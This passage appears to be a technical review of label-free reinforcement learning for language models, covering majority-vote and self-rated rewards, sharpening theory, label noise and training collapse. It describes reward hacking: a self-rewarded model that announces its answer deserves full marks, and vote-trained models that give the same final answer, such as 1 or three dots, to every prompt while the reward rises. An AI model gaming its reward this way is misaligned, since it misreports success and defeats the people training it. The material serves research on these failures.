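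Countdown is also an unusually favourable case. A short program can check its arithmetic perfectly, and the team used one to measure the results. Self-checks would be most useful where no such program exists, but checking tends to be harder there too. On OlympiadBench's competition problems, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B spotted only 12.5% and 8.8% of their wrong answers. A checker that approves nearly everything gives every answer in most groups the same reward, so those groups provide no training signal. The Countdown result supports self-checking on tasks where the check is a short, explicit procedure, but provides little support for it on harder tasks.

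When a model rates itself without a standard, training can produce very different behaviors. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself, such as questions about feelings and AI risk. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and GRPO used the number as the reward. The rating reply earned a separate reward only for containing a valid number, so training didn't directly encourage higher ratings.

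All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced different personalities. One called itself the Guardian Angel of China, one learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model had always denied having feelings. Many trained versions claimed human-like feelings, but Zhong found that a number of these answered yes to almost any question.

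Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and its prompts, model and training all differ from the Countdown experiment's. Even so, the contrast fits a simple explanation. Each Countdown solution is either valid or invalid, so a reasonably good checker pushes training in the same direction in every run. A question about the model's feelings has no such standard, so small random differences in early answers and ratings can grow until the runs produce models with different habits.

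### Where label-free training overlaps with RLVR

Zhao and colleagues rightly present *Absolute Zero* as a form of RLVR, because the solver earns a reward for matching the interpreter's output, which serves as the gold label. The method is also label-free in the sense that matters for cost, since no person wrote the questions or the answers. A method can be both verifiable and label-free because the first term describes how the reward relates to correctness and the second describes who had to supply the answers.

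R-Zero also separates writing questions from solving them and needs no human answers. But its reward comes from a vote, so it is an intrinsic method and, like the others, can reinforce common mistakes. Knowing that a model learned from "zero data" is therefore not enough to answer the most important question, whether a wrong answer would earn more reward if the model became surer of it. It would with a vote and might with a self-check, but it wouldn't with an interpreter or a proof checker.

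One-sided checks give a verifiable result only when they reject an answer, because a wrong answer can also pass. Next-token rewards compare the model's output with text from outside the model, but what the author wrote may be false.

Programs can fully check whether an answer is correct mostly in mathematics and programming, where answer keys are already cheap or free. In law or medicine, a program can usually check only part of the work, such as whether a cited case exists. One-sided checks are therefore the most realistic external reward in many of the fields where labels cost the most, but the published experiments haven't tested them there.

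## How updates from majority votes compare with updates from correct answers

When the majority answer to a question is wrong, training on the vote and training on the correct answer push the model in different directions on that question. Training on votes can still work, for which there are two explanations. He and colleagues analyse one question at a time and conclude that training makes the model surer of the answer it already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, analyse the combined update from a batch of questions, in which the effects of wrong votes can cancel out. If only the single-question explanation were true, the model would keep giving the wrong majority answer, but under the batch explanation, training on other questions can correct it.

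### The update for a single question

He and colleagues start from the usual training objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. For a fixed reward r, the policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, responses that give the majority answer get a factor of exp(1/β) and all others get a factor of 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer before the step and p′ is its probability afterwards,

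p′/(1 − p′) = exp(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor at every full step. With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the increase is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. In the modulo problem, suppose the policy gives the wrong answer 4 with probability 62.5% and the correct answer 13 with probability 25%. Two full steps raise 4 to 92% and lower 13 to 5%.

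This calculation uses the policy from the previous step as the new reference. If the reference stays at the original model, the answer that started at 40% stays at 64% when the step is repeated with the same majority answer. But a fixed reference does little to limit the increase in practice, because researchers use penalty weights (β) far below 1. With the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, exp(1/β) is about 72 billion, so a single full step would take the majority answer to almost 100%. Real training is slower because each gradient update covers only part of a full step.

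The closed form and the term "sharpening" come from earlier work. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of, as measured by a reward computed from the original model. They accept that a model can't create new information by training on its own output, so the possible gain is computational. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so a model may rarely produce its most probable response. In their tests, sampling 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Their reward stays fixed, whereas He and colleagues study a vote that the changing policy repeats at every step.

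*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that vote rewards drive the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes during training. They checked this with 1,024 rollouts per question, but their ordinary runs use 8, and a sample that small often produces a different majority answer. *PowerFlow* (2026) removes the assumption by averaging the reward over all the samples the policy could produce. The policy still ends up with a single answer, but the theorem covers only this averaged process, not a run with random samples.

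### How fast one answer takes over

According to the theorem of He and colleagues, the total probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically, with each step multiplying it by a factor that approaches exp(−1/β). With β = 1, each step would eventually leave those answers with about 37% of the probability they had before it.

That rate requires full steps. For partial steps, the proof defines step efficiency as the fraction of the distance to the optimum that one update covers, and assumes it never falls below some positive minimum f. After enough steps, each further update multiplies the remainder by at most 1 − f(1 − exp(−1/β)). With β = 1 and f = 0.1, this factor is about 0.94, compared with 0.37 for full steps, so the bound shrinks much more slowly but still geometrically.

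The assumption may fail under GRPO, because a unanimous group gives no signal, and groups become unanimous more often as the model converges on one answer. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. It considers a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, leaves out the KL penalty and clipping, and tracks the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer.

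With three rollouts, the model learns only when the group splits two to one. Two correct rollouts, which have probability 3p²(1 − p), push the logit up. One correct rollout, which has probability 3p(1 − p)², pushes it down by the same amount. The average rate of change of the logit is

√2 × η × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where η is the learning rate. If p is above one half, the correct answer goes to 100%, and if p is below one half, it goes to zero. With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with a much smaller share, as long as it is the most common.

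To get the rate of change of p itself, multiply by another p(1 − p). Near the end, when the losing answer has a small probability ε, this gives

dε/dt ≈ −√2 × η × ε²

and ε shrinks roughly as 1/time. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as going from 10% to 1%, whereas under geometric convergence both take the same time. The step efficiency in this model falls towards zero along with ε, so the minimum that the theorem needs doesn't exist. A larger group changes the constant but not the shape of the curve, once disagreement is so rare that a group seldom contains more than one dissenting rollout.

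*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved a similar result for fixed rewards and exact gradients. With plain policy gradient, the gap to the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/time, and only the constant factor can be improved. Adding an entropy bonus makes convergence geometric, but the policy it converges to keeps some randomness.

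The measurements don't follow the three-rollout model either. He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the majority answer rose from 13% of rollouts at the first step to 91% at step 20, 99.0% at step 40 and 99.8% at step 50. A 1/time curve through steps 20 and 40 would leave 0.7% of rollouts with other answers at step 50, but only 0.2% (two rollouts) remained. The other three problems also converged faster than such a curve. This makes sense because a group of 1,024 still contains about ten dissenting rollouts when the majority answer has 99%, so the signal lasts much longer than with three. The tendency towards a single answer is therefore much better established than the geometric rate.

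### Gains that the single-question account doesn't explain

He and colleagues also tested sharpening by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, for 100 epochs with eight rollouts at a time. The reward was the average log-probability of the response, not a vote, so the experiment tests sharpening in general more than the formula above. Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct for only 3 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

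The result for each problem depended mainly on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. On the two problems that improved, the model's greedy answer was wrong at first but its most confident rollout was usually right, so sharpening moved it towards the correct answer.

They then trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and tested it on two problems it hadn't trained on. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems on which the model had improved when it trained on them directly, so sharpening could already correct them easily. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer can help with another question, but not how often that happens.

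A larger test used 32 problems from DAPO-17k, chosen because the model's majority answer over 64 rollouts was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, all the pseudo-labels were wrong, and a growing share of the model's rollouts gave the same wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Better formatting could account for part of the gain, since even random rewards can raise the scores of some Qwen models.

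Majority-vote accuracy can improve too. Wilson and colleagues point out that maj@64 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on MATH-500. If each question converged on its initial majority answer, maj@64 would stay roughly the same. *SIMIT* (2026) attributes such gains to improving pseudo-labels and to shared parameters, which let training on one question affect another. A model that adapts to one question in isolation can't benefit from other questions, so nothing corrects an initially wrong majority.

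### Adding up a batch of questions

GRPO adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and then updates the shared parameters once. Wilson and colleagues found that nearly all of the change in a model's output on a question came from the gradients of other questions in the batch. The question's own gradient contributed between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change for two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 64.

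A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on its own question in a large batch. Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 76 questions in its first training batch. The update from majority votes still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them, according to a first-order estimate.

Wrong votes could still do damage by adding up across questions. To measure this, Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into a part that points along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

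vote update = (1 − s) × gold update + E

Here s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of the gold update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + R²)

Shrinkage works like a lower learning rate, and only misdirection turns the update away from the gold direction.

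To see how misdirection depends on the batch, suppose each question's gold gradient has a component of length 1 in a direction common to all questions and a component of length 6 in its own direction. (For Qwen3-4B-Base, the common part was about 2.6% of the squared length, close to these proportions.) Suppose also that 40% of the votes are wrong, and each wrong vote adds an error of length 6 at right angles to the gold update. The common components add up in proportion to the number of questions. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number.

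| Questions | Directions of the errors | R | Cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Unrelated | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | Unrelated | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 100 | All the same | 2.06 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | All the same | 2.40 | 0.39 |

When the errors in the majority votes are unrelated, a larger batch brings the update from those votes closer to the update from correct answers, even though 40% of the votes are still wrong. A larger batch doesn't help if the errors push the update in the same direction.

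In Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote errors were nearly unrelated from one question to another. For questions with a wrong majority, the average cosine between the gold gradients of two questions was 0.0066, while the average cosine between their vote errors was 0.0002, no higher than for a random reward. Even a cosine of 0.0066 makes a large difference when hundreds of gradients are added together.

### Comparing the two updates on five models

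Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, so a raw cosine would understate how well votes match gold labels. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this by splitting the questions into two halves and measuring three cosines across them:

- X, between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other
- Y, between the gold updates on the two halves
- Z, between the vote updates on the two halves

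The noise-corrected cosine is X/√(YZ). Sampling noise lowers X, Y and Z, but its effect cancels in the ratio. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosine is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

| Model | Gold with gold (Y) | Votes with gold (X) | Noise-corrected cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 | 0.965–1.043 |
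| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 | 0.988–1.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 | 0.968–1.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 | 0.921–1.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 | 0.940–1.073 |

For all five models, updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates from correct answers, within the margin of error. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose interval is narrow, while the interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct includes a cosine of 0.92 between the two updates.

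The noise-corrected cosine describes an unlimited batch. On a real batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between the two updates was 0.927, an angle of about 22 degrees. That figure excludes 92 of the 256 questions, because the rollouts for each of them all got the same gold reward and so gave no gold gradient. Majority votes can still give a gradient on such questions. Including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, which implies a cosine of about 0.89 for the full batch. The noise-corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, so these extra errors also seem to point in mostly unrelated directions.

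### Random and shared label errors

If the direction of the errors matters more than their number, randomly changing many gold rewards should do little harm. When each gold reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability q, the expected reward becomes (1 − 2q)r + q. Subtracting the group average removes the constant q, so the expected update is 1 − 2q times the gold update. With 20% of the rewards flipped at random, the expected update would be 60% as long but have the same direction.

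Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by comparing random flips with flips that followed a rule. For every question, the rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Noise-corrected cosine, random flips | Noise-corrected cosine, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

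Randomly flipping up to 30% of the rewards left the update's direction intact. With the length rule, flipping 20% cut the update's cosine with the gold direction to 0.287, and after flipping about 30%, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction. Majority votes gave 7.5% of the responses a wrong reward, but the resulting update had a cosine of 0.997, so their errors behaved like random flips.

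Rewards that favour the same kind of response on every question did slightly worse. A learned reward model had a cosine of 0.982, and self-certainty had a cosine of 0.902, or 0.969 after a correction for response length. With the same correction, self-certainty reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models, which may help explain why confidence rewards have often done little for Llama.

These cosines describe single updates, and wrong labels look more harmful over full training runs. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were wrong answers from the same model. Earlier researchers had found that training on these labels did little harm, but about 16% of the labels were actually correct or otherwise unsuitable. With those removed, training only on wrong labels gave accuracy 8.5 to 10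 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding any response with a boxed answer.

The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang object to tests with random flips because rule-based checkers are consistent, so a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer every time. They also trained on the data three times, so each wrong label could affect the model repeatedly. The small loss at 10% fits the batch account reasonably well. At 100%, no correct labels remain to outweigh the wrong ones, so that result doesn't test whether errors cancel.

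*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training with up to 30% of labels corrupted gave results close to those with clean labels in most settings. The effect of higher corruption varied a lot. Qwen tolerated 70% corruption in mathematics and science, while Llama's performance fell at 50%.

Human labeling mistakes may harm training more than random ones. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, the SQL benchmark, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original labels gave accuracy 5 to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. Annotators who misunderstand a database in the same way would make errors in the same direction, but the experiment didn't measure whether this happened.

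### What gold labels add after 20 steps

To see whether similar updates lead to similar models, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. At each step, both runs used the same 256 questions from DeepScaleR, with 16 rollouts per question. They tested both models on MATH-500.

After 20 steps, the accuracy of single responses had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. But majority accuracy (maj@64) rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold labels. Votes therefore gave about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of the gold-label gain in majority accuracy.

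This is roughly what the single-question account predicts. Training on votes mainly makes a single response more likely to match the answer that the majority would have chosen anyway. But some majority answers did change. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these (20%) had a correct one after 20 steps of training on votes, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. The model hadn't trained on these problems, apart from one duplicate and two near-duplicates that made little difference, so the improvement came from training on other questions.

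Misdirection in individual updates doesn't explain why gold labels did better than majority votes. By step 20, misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24, and the majority-vote updates contained 98% of the gold component. Doubling the batch to 512 questions, which should reduce misdirection further, didn't eliminate the gap between gold labels and majority votes at step 10.

Part of the explanation may be that small errors accumulate over many steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the vote errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. Their sum therefore grew slightly faster than a sum of unrelated errors would. The model trained on votes also became more likely to repeat its wrong majority answers, even while the combined update pointed almost in the gold direction. The gap between its vote reward and its true accuracy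 grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the gold run it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10.

The comparison covers only one trained model, and Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues repeated both 26-step runs with another random seed and compared all four at step 10, where the gold-label runs scored 4.9 points higher than the majority-vote runs in maj@64 on the hardest problems. Runs with the same reward differed by 1 point or less, so the gap is probably not due to chance, but two runs per reward is a small sample. Step 10 was also unusual in the main run, because the cosine between the vote and gold updates fell to 0.81 and gold updates agreed poorly even with one another, which the team couldn't explain.

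### Small batches, old votes and repeated questions

The two accounts are based partly on different training conditions. Wilson and colleagues used large batches of 256 questions from a set of 29,000. Twenty-six steps cover less than a quarter of the set, so wrong votes had little chance to build up on any one question. In the 25-problem experiment, He and colleagues trained on a single problem 100 times, with no other question in the batch to outweigh a wrong preference.

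A question's own gradient has more influence in batches smaller than 256 questions. With eight questions per batch, it accounted for about 3% of the change in that question's output for Qwen3-4B-Base, 10% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 30% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When a model trains on only a few questions at a time, wrong votes are therefore likely to harm those questions more than the results with 256 suggest.

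Old votes are also less useful than new ones. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current policy's votes with votes from the original model. The old votes were nearly as accurate, with a correct majority on 33% of questions compared with 35% for the current votes, but they produced only 63% of the gold component, compared with 98%. Storing the votes from the start of training would save computation but weaken the update.

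He et al. ran an extreme version of this. They collected votes on 1,024 questions once, then made 1,024 updates, each from a single question, without voting again. The model came to agree completely with the stored votes, and its accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell to zero. The experiment combined old votes with the smallest possible batch, so it doesn't show which did more harm.

With repeated passes over a large set, wrong votes could build up even in large batches. Such training does eventually collapse, but Wilson and colleagues compared update directions only up to step 20. It remains unknown whether the errors begin to share a direction before accuracy falls, or whether the small shared component they found is enough to cause the collapse alone.

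## Why training collapses and how to detect it

Majority-vote training usually helps at first, and for a while it can match training with gold labels. If it continues long enough, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, sometimes almost to zero. Researchers call this collapse. In the worst cases the model gives the same answer to every question, including those it used to get right, so wrong votes on individual questions can't fully explain collapse.

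### Early gains and later losses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first reported this pattern for voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 rollouts per question, a method they call self-rewarded training (SRT), and tested it on AIME and AMC problems outside the training data. When they trained on the MATH dataset or 919 older AIME problems, SRT's best accuracy was about the same as with gold labels. On the harder DAPO dataset, SRT's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the gold-label run's final performance. It then fell, while the gold-label run kept improving. SRT also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

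Accuracy fell just as the vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random tokens followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. A policy can earn the maximum vote reward this way because its answers to each question all match.

He et al. tested whether better training settings would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, and rewards from majority voting at first matched or beat rewards from gold labels on three benchmarks. They then varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts across five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. When they combined all the settings that had made training more stable, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. This run used only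 one small model, but it makes a simple tuning mistake an unlikely explanation for the collapse.

### A model that answers 1 to everything

The clearest case is in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026). Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on 7,500 MATH problems, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, almost every final answer was 1. About 2.4% of the gold answers are 1, so answering 1 to every question would have scored about the same. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, with one point for agreeing with the majority and one for giving an answer the program could extract.

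A model's reasoning can remain correct after this kind of collapse. One problem asked for the sum of the x-values at which y = (5x² − 9)/(3x² + 5x + 2) has vertical asymptotes. A model trained on votes found the correct values, −2/3 and −1, and added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point on each type of token. It rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. Their explanation is that the vote depends only on the final answer, while the KL penalty adds up over every token in the response. Changing a few answer tokens can therefore increase agreement with a much smaller penalty than changing hundreds of reasoning tokens.

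Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer didn't solve the problem. The team tried three process reward models, separate networks that grade the steps of a solution. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 training steps, as accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2%. A similar failure occurred on a writing task, where the reward favoured low entropy in the answer section. The model soon replied to nearly every prompt with three dots.

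A single answer can spread to every question because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes the answer "1" more likely on one question can make it slightly more likely on others, where it then gets more votes. If each question converged independently on its own majority answer, the model would make different mistakes on different questions.

### Why small sets of questions are more stable

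He and colleagues also found that collapse depends on the number of training questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k for exactly 600 updates, with 32 questions per update:

| Questions in the set | Average uses of each question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapsed |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapsed |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapsed |
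| 16,384 | 1 | Collapsed |

They ran the three smallest sets with three random seeds each. The runs with 32 questions never collapsed, and those with 512 always did.

The stable runs repeated each question most often, so repetition alone doesn't cause collapse. With only 32 questions, the model soon gives the same answer to each one on every attempt, so it gets no further training signal and stops changing. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still vary, so training keeps pushing it towards agreement. The KL divergence from the starting model fits this explanation: after 600 steps, it was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice as high with 512.

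Training on a small dataset is less likely to collapse, which favours test-time training because benchmarks are often small. He et al. compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on all of DAPO-17k, using 40 questions per update in both runs. The AMC run improved and then levelled off, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose. The DAPO run improved and then declined. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

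A small set doesn't guarantee correct answers, though. The two weakest models in the earlier TTRL runs on the 2025 AIME collapsed despite training on only 30 problems. Even when accuracy rises, the model can lose the ability to find other answers. Ye and colleagues applied test-time training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on five mathematics benchmarks. The average accuracy of single responses rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, but the average share of problems that the model solved at least once in 4 to 16 attempts fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. (The paper describes a fall from 36.92 to 35.09 as a loss of average accuracy, but those two figures combine both measures.)

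### How a shared preference can take over

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size with a model simple enough to solve. Every question has two possible answers, + and −. Half of the questions start out leaning towards + and half towards −. The logit of question i, which is positive if the policy favours + and negative if it favours −, is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

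Here uᵢ is a parameter specific to question i, v is a parameter shared by all questions, and the coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each question. In a language model, v could be a general tendency to answer 1.

Collapse develops as follows:

1. As in the earlier three-rollout example, voting pushes each question towards the answer it already favours. The average push is F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of answering +.
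2. In a set of N questions, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal. The shared parameter v receives a signal from every question.
3. At first, the pushes on v from the + questions and the − questions cancel.
4. Random sampling then moves v slightly, say towards +. If the logits started at 0.5 and −0.5 and the shift is 0.1, they become 0.6 and −0.4. The pushes are now +0.067 and −0.047, so they no longer cancel, and v moves further towards +.
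5. The shift keeps growing as long as the questions are undecided, which means that their logits lie between −1.32 and 1.32. At 1.32, the policy gives its favoured answer 79% of the time.
6. Beyond that point, a shared shift shrinks. With logits of 2 and −2, a shift of 0.1 gives pushes of +0.076 and −0.084, which move v back.

The outcome depends on whether the questions settle on their own answers before v becomes large enough to change them. Adding questions slows the settling, because each question gets a smaller share of the updates. It doesn't slow the growth of v. Above a critical number of questions, v wins and they all end up with the same answer. That number is approximately

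N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F\*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random shift, a is the size of the initial logits, and F\* is 0.0962, the value of F at the 1.32 boundary.

Suppose the coupling λ is 0.1 and the initial shift δ is 0.01, so ln(1/δ) is 4.61. If the initial logits are 0.5, F(a) is 0.0576 and ln[F\*/F(a)] is 0.514. The critical number is then 4.61/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 900 questions. If the initial logits are 1.0, F(a) is 0.0909, the logarithm falls to 0.0574, and the critical number rises to about 8,000.

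| Initial logit | Probability of the favoured answer | Critical number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | about 900 |
| 1.0 | 73% | about 8,000 |
| above 1.32 | above 79% | none |

A modest increase in confidence therefore makes the safe set about nine times as large. Doubling the coupling λ to 0.2 divides both numbers by four.

The formula is only approximate. For a logit of 0.5, the threshold is about 700 questions when the equations are solved without random sampling, and about 536 in Ding's simulations, which include it. In those simulations, the initial majority answer was correct for 80% of the questions. Above the threshold, accuracy still fell from 80% to 50% while the vote reward rose to 0.999, so this kind of collapse can happen even when most majority answers start out correct.

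### Tests on a small network

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The task was to predict whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network with labels for a while, then with majority votes alone.

One version of the network had a symmetry that removed the shared direction. Swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its preference, so no parameter change could push every question towards the same answer. None of its 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs collapsed when Ding added a strong shared parameter back. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. An ordinary version of the network also collapsed more often with more questions, as in the experiment on DAPO subsets.

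The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. Ding used measurements of each network before training to predict whether most runs would collapse, and was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One confident network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift. These errors arise partly because the formula treats the coupling between questions as fixed, when it changes during training.

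Ding also tried to prevent collapse with an entropy bonus, which rewards a balance between + and − answers across the batch. It discourages a single common answer but still lets the model become confident on each question. In the simulations, a large enough bonus stopped the collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus and none of 24 did with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The bonus blocked one shared direction but let another take over, so the network gave a balanced mix of confident answers that followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

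Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and nobody knows the value of λ for one. With a suitable λ, the formula could reproduce the threshold between 128 and 512 questions that He and colleagues found, but other values could produce many other thresholds. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, but it can't yet predict how many questions are safe.

### Why errors can cancel first and build up later

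The theory is compatible with the finding by Wilson and colleagues that vote errors on different questions mostly cancel, provided the shared shift starts small. In Ding's model, the pushes on v also cancel at first, and a shift that grows from a tiny value is hard to detect early. Wilson and colleagues did find a small error component common across steps. The collapse on DAPO took hundreds of steps, which gave this component far longer to build up than in their 20-step comparison.

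Their run already showed signs of trouble. The share of responses with an extractable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, and entropy rose sharply after step 15. The team didn't analyse what happened after that.

The two papers differ on whether new questions protect a longer run from collapse. Wilson and colleagues expect failures when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate, so they recommend fresh, varied questions. In Ding's model, a constant supply of fresh questions doesn't protect training for long, because no question gets enough updates to settle.

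The evidence so far favours Ding on this point. Training on the set of 16,384 questions collapsed when the model had seen each one about once. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 of the 17,398 questions and began to fall before the model had finished its first pass. But these runs used 32 and 16 questions per update, compared with 256 for Wilson and colleagues, and vote errors cancel less well in small batches. A run of several hundred updates with 256 fresh questions each would be a better test.

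### Weak models and hard questions

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) tested label-free training on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Weaker models often ended up less accurate than they started. The smaller models' reasoning wasn't long or varied enough to learn from. The difficulty of the training questions also strongly affected the outcome.

A model's earlier training can greatly affect how long it lasts before collapsing, and a larger model doesn't always last longer. When He and colleagues trained four models on DAPO-17k with majority votes, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. A version of the Llama model with supervised fine-tuning improved before it collapsed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

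A strong starting model can delay the decline but not prevent it. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on MATH for ten passes, and its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% before falling to 75.1%. This failure was much milder than the 1.7-billion-parameter model's, but the final checkpoint was still slightly worse than the base model.

Harder questions also seem to make collapse happen sooner. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall during the first pass through DAPO, but only after more than two passes through the easier MATH set. A model gives more wrong majority answers to hard questions and is less confident about them, and either could explain the earlier collapse. In Ding's theory, lower confidence gives a shared preference more time to grow. Weak models have both problems too. Separating the two causes would require questions on which a model is confident but wrong.

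### Using collapse to choose a base model

He et al. test whether a base model is worth training with ordinary RLVR by measuring how soon it collapses. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the number of updates with majority-vote rewards before reward accuracy (the share of rewards that match those from gold labels) falls below 1%. A model that takes longer to collapse should gain more from RLVR.

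They tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, using settings that speed up collapse to make the test faster. The models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer generally improved more from training with gold labels. The number of steps a model lasted also predicted this improvement better than the gap between its accuracy on one attempt and its success rate over 256 attempts. Testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full RLVR runs.

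This is useful evidence, but seven models is a small sample. Three of them failed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. The test may be better at rejecting weak models than at ranking strong ones.

The paper also says that the test needs no gold labels, but the measure it defines does need them. Although majority-vote training needs no labels, calculating reward accuracy does. At 32 questions per step, following the longest-lasting model for 195 steps takes labels for up to 6,240 questions. This makes no practical difference on DAPO-17k, where the answers are free, but it matters in a field where each answer costs hundreds of dollars.

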